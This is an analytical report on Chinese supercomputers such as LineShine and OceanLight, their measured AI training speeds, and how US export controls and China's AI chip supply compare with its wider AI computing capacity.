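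Memory shaped much of the design. Zhang and colleagues split each image sequence among four groups of cores that can share memory, and spread the optimizer data over several nodes. They reserved high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the calculations that gained most from it and left the rest in DDR memory. Changes like these, along with better matrix routines, cut the time for a training step on a single node from 51 seconds to 5. An 8-billion-parameter version did not run until they reorganised the memory. They also cut the overhead of PyTorch, the standard AI software, from about 24 percent of the running time to 2 percent.

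On 20,480 nodes, the 6.3-billion-parameter model trained at 1.54 EFLOPS, or 15.7 percent of the BF16 peak. The arithmetic alone ran at 2.16 EFLOPS, so communication and data loading slowed training considerably. Zhang and colleagues compare this with earlier runs, including one in which MegaScale trained a 175-billion-parameter language model at 2.17 EFLOPS on 12,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs, at 55 percent of their peak. LineShine was slower with more than three times as many processors. However, it reached a far higher share of its peak than the other large CPU machine on the list, where a much smaller cosmology model reached about 2 percent.

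The speed tests lasted 20 steps, and the team averaged the last ten. The team also reports results for reconstructed images, so it must have trained some version of the model for longer. Land-cover classification software lost only about 1 percent of its accuracy on images reconstructed after 10,000-fold compression. But the 20-step tests are too short to show that LineShine completed a long training run at full scale, or that it would stay stable during one.

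### Language models and other AI uses

LineShine ranked fourth on the HPL-MxP benchmark in June 2026 with 7.92 EFLOPS, according to TOP500. That is about 72 percent of the machine's FP16 peak, compared with 15.7 percent in training. The benchmark spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications, which suit the hardware. Training adds many smaller operations and much more data movement, so the training figure is more useful for anyone planning to train a transformer there.

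Official accounts do not claim that LineShine has trained a language model. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) quotes Lei Kai of the Shenzhen Computer Federation, who listed "scientific AI and large-model inference" among its uses. Inference means running an existing model. Before the machine's debut, Mujtaba wrote in *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs* that it would support models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which could mean only inference.

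Much of the scientific work uses trained models inside larger simulations. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics…* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network to calculate the forces in a magnetic material with up to 1.34 trillion atoms. The program peaked at 48.5 petaFLOPS in FP64, about 2 percent of what the hardware could do. The network needs many small calculations on irregular lists of neighbouring atoms, which the matrix units do little to speed up. Dongarra also describes an AI weather model that produced a 30-day forecast with 10,240 variants in two hours, and a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds that took 22.6 hours.

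When the supercomputing centre in Guangzhou unveiled Tianhe Xingyi in December 2023, it expected the system to help meet demand for training large AI models, according to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023). The centre described only this intended use and did not name a model or report a speed or result.

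## What the machines show about Chinese AI compute under export controls

The United States restricted Chinese supercomputing years before it restricted AI chips. These are the main steps:

| Date | Who or what the rule covers | What needs a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | US goods, including processors |
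| June 2019 | Sugon, the Hygon chip companies, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | US goods |
| April 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers | US goods |
| October 2022 | Large supercomputers, advanced AI chips and advanced chip factories in China | Many foreign-made chips as well; US chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | HBM bound for China |
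| November 2026 | Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies; five more countries | Advanced AI chips |

The first three steps were additions to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says the seven organisations added in the third step bought US goods for work that supported China's military or its weapons programmes. Suppliers need a licence to provide them with anything covered by US export regulations, and the bureau's default is to refuse.

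Being on the US blacklist cuts a centre off from US processors, servers and design software, but a chip made in a foreign factory does not always count as a US good. TSMC made processors in Taiwan for Phytium, one of the three designers, according to TechSpot's *US adds seven more Chinese supercomputing entities to blacklist*. The October 2022 rule largely closed this gap. It covers chips that foreign factories make with US tools or software, if the chips are for a Chinese supercomputer or for any of 28 bodies already on the list.

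The 2022 rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Four of LineShine's 92 cabinets would meet that threshold, as would about 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips, so the definition also covers fairly small AI clusters.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The bureau also requires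 licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, and has made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

### Who makes the processors

OceanLight is a poor test of the 2021 listing's effect. Morgan places it at the Qingdao centre, which the rule does not list. He also dates its start to March 2021, a month before the rule took effect, so the builders must have had their processors by then.

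The Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center designed the processor in TaihuLight and probably designed OceanLight's SW26010-Pro. The Next Platform described the chip as made on a 14-nanometre process, and Morgan thinks SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, manufactured it. The timing is consistent with this, since SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. But the design centre was not yet on the Entity List, so it could also have used a foreign factory, as Phytium could.

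LineShine is a better test. The Shenzhen centre, which houses it, has been on the list since 2021. In *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine*, Ling (2026) reports that the centre's deputy director, Huang Xiaohui, said the centre had finished deploying the machine by the end of 2025 and called it fully domestic, from hardware to core software.

US rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for the Shenzhen centre or for Huawei, which Morgan credits as co-designer of the LX2 processor. SMIC is therefore the obvious candidate to have made the chip, probably with a process more advanced than 14 nanometres, though this is inference. Morgan also suspects that each LX2 has more than its 304 active cores, so that a chip with a few faulty ones is still usable. Designers everywhere include spare cores, but they help most when a factory produces many defects.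 A laboratory could identify the process by cutting open a chip and measuring its transistors.

### From FLOPS to training runs

A common unit for AI capacity is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100. That chip went on sale in 2022 and peaks at 989 teraFLOPS in FP16. OceanLight's FP16 peak of 5.31 EFLOPS converts as follows:

5.31 × 10^18 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 5,400 H100s

A large training run can be measured against 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the training that follows the first pass through the text, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant there, Vladimir Nesov,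 guesses that the largest Claude models took more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

At BaGuaLu's best speed of 1.18 EFLOPS, OceanLight does about 10^23 FLOP a day, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 980 days. The table gives the same calculation for other systems. The first two rows use speeds that teams measured in training. The others assume 22 to 35 percent of peak speed, the range between BaGuaLu and its successor on GPUs.

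| System | H100-equivalents | Training speed (EFLOPS) | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight, 96,000 nodes | 5,400 | 1.18 | 980 |
| LineShine, 20,480 nodes | 10,000 | 1.54 | 750 |
| CNIS, 5,632 nodes | 21,400 | 4.7–7.4 | 155–250 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 18–28 | 41–66 |
| Colossus 2 (US) | 1.1 million | 250–390 | 3–5 |

The CNIS row is the least certain of the three supercomputer rows, because the only training speed the machine's users have published is 1.05 EFLOPS in FP32. At that speed, the run would take three years. The figures in every row are also for a machine that never breaks down and has no other users.

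Smaller runs would take these machines days or weeks. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take OceanLight three days at BaGuaLu's speed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take OceanLight about a month and CNIS about a week. If the software worked reliably, these machines could train a useful language model, though probably not one of the best of 2026.

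OceanLight mattered more when it was new. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows about 120-fold in four years, so a machine that stays the same size loses about 99 percent of its share.

### How they compare with China's AI clusters

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips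 and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to somewhere between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s. Even the low end is close to the combined total for OceanLight, LineShine and CNIS of about 37,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's October estimates that the United States acquired 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent of the capacity but 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Chips that China both makes and packages would not appear in those records, so the Chinese share is probably less certain than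 the American one.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large sites, three of them in China, adds up to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's AI capacity. That implies about 44 million worldwide and 4.4 million in China. The list includes sites still under construction, so these figures are approximate, but the three supercomputers discussed here come to less than 1 percent of the Chinese total.

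Other sources of computing power are also larger than the supercomputers. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* put the foreign capacity that China uses remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents and forecast a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the November rule, which targets this kind of access.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at $40,000 per H100-equivalent, it would amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of the three supercomputers.

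### Where Chinese developers train language models

Chinese companies mostly train language models on clusters of AI chips. One example is Pangu Ultra MoE, which Huawei described in 2025. It is the same broad kind of model as BaGuaLu's, with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips at 30 percent of their peak speed and reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model at the time.

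Huawei needed far fewer processors than BaGuaLu because each of its processors does much more FP16 arithmetic. Huawei could also keep its cluster on one job until training finished, whereas a national supercomputing centre has to share its machine among climate scientists, chemists, engineers and others.

The pattern is similar in the United States, where the leading language models come from company data centres. In 2023 a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the training of a trillion-parameter language model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs, but measured its speed and did not complete the training. Aurora's best-known AI run is AERIS, a weather model that Argonne National Laboratory trained in 2025 at 10.2 EFLOPS. At that speed Aurora could do 10^26 FLOP in under four months. The lack of a finished language model from OceanLight or LineShine is weak evidence that the machines can't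 produce one, because national laboratories with faster machines have not taken on that work either.

### What may be missing from the count

A published run proves that a machine at least as large as the one reported existed and worked for as long as the run lasted. The measured speed is a lower limit on what the hardware can do. One run doesn't establish how many similar machines exist or how much of their time goes to AI. If AI work got a tenth of OceanLight's time, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take most of a year instead of a month.

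CNIS is the best reason to think that China may have other undisclosed machines. It became publicly known through a prize entry, and a company or military laboratory with the same hardware would have less reason to publish.

Even so, ten more machines the size of CNIS would add only about 214,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the rough estimate for China's total. They would matter more to an agreement to limit AI training than to that total. backslashN worries that low training requirements make such agreements hard to verify, since a small, unmonitored cluster could be enough. No ranking lists CNIS, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a year if the assumed speeds are right.

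### Have the controls worked?

Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, calls LineShine "a direct answer to years of US export controls". If the controls were meant to keep China from building exascale machines, there is a strong case that they failed. By Morgan's account, China reached exascale before the United States did, and on two separate designs. Its machines also kept improving. LineShine has a third as many cores as the full OceanLight, but each core has about 5.5 times the peak FP64 performance. Morgan argues that a country that wants to design aircraft and nuclear weapons will pay for inefficient machines if it has to, and that China can easily afford them.

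Some evidence also suggests that the controls sped up domestic chip design. After Washington blocked Intel accelerators for the Tianhe-2 upgrade in 2015, NUDT used its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, instead, and Tianhe-3 contains a descendant of that chip. The Sunway line is weaker evidence because China already had a supercomputer with Sunway processors in 2011, so some domestic design work would have happened without the controls.

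The opposing case rests on how little computing power Huawei produces. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. The comparison depends on the number format. Somala and Bye's figures make a B300 worth about 3.5 H100s, whereas Cottier and Bye use 2.5, but that difference is far too small to close the gap.

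Somala and Bye think manufacturing is the main cause of Huawei's lag. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and they don't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Huawei can make its chips bigger, which raises cost and the number of defects, or design them for shorter number formats. It also plans to join 8,192 chips into one system, compared with the 72 joined by Nvidia's fastest links, but communication between distant chips is slower. Stacking layers of logic would help more, but Huawei won't have this in its Ascend chips until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly will in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind for the rest of the decade.

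Power is a weaker constraint. Chips made with older processes use more electricity for the same work, and Morgan describes the earlier exascale machines as hot and large, but Cottier and Bye point out that China has plenty of energy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be a tighter constraint. LineShine alone has as much HBM as about 19,000 H100s with 80 GB each, and it is unclear where that memory came from. The builders may find it hard to buy that much again if they used foreign stock from before the December 2024 rule, but if a Chinese company made the memory, the rule is already less effective.

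Both sides have good evidence because they judge the controls by different aims. LineShine needed about 45,000 processors, equal in number to 3 percent of the AI chips Huawei will make this year. A government can get that many from a factory with poor yields if it is willing to pay, so export controls were never likely to stop a single prestigious machine. Supplying AI companies takes millions of chips, and the controls do seem to limit that supply.

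Export controls limit individual training runs least. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model near the frontier, Horinger could do that much computation in about two months. A chip shortage would do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run beforehand and how many users they can serve afterwards.
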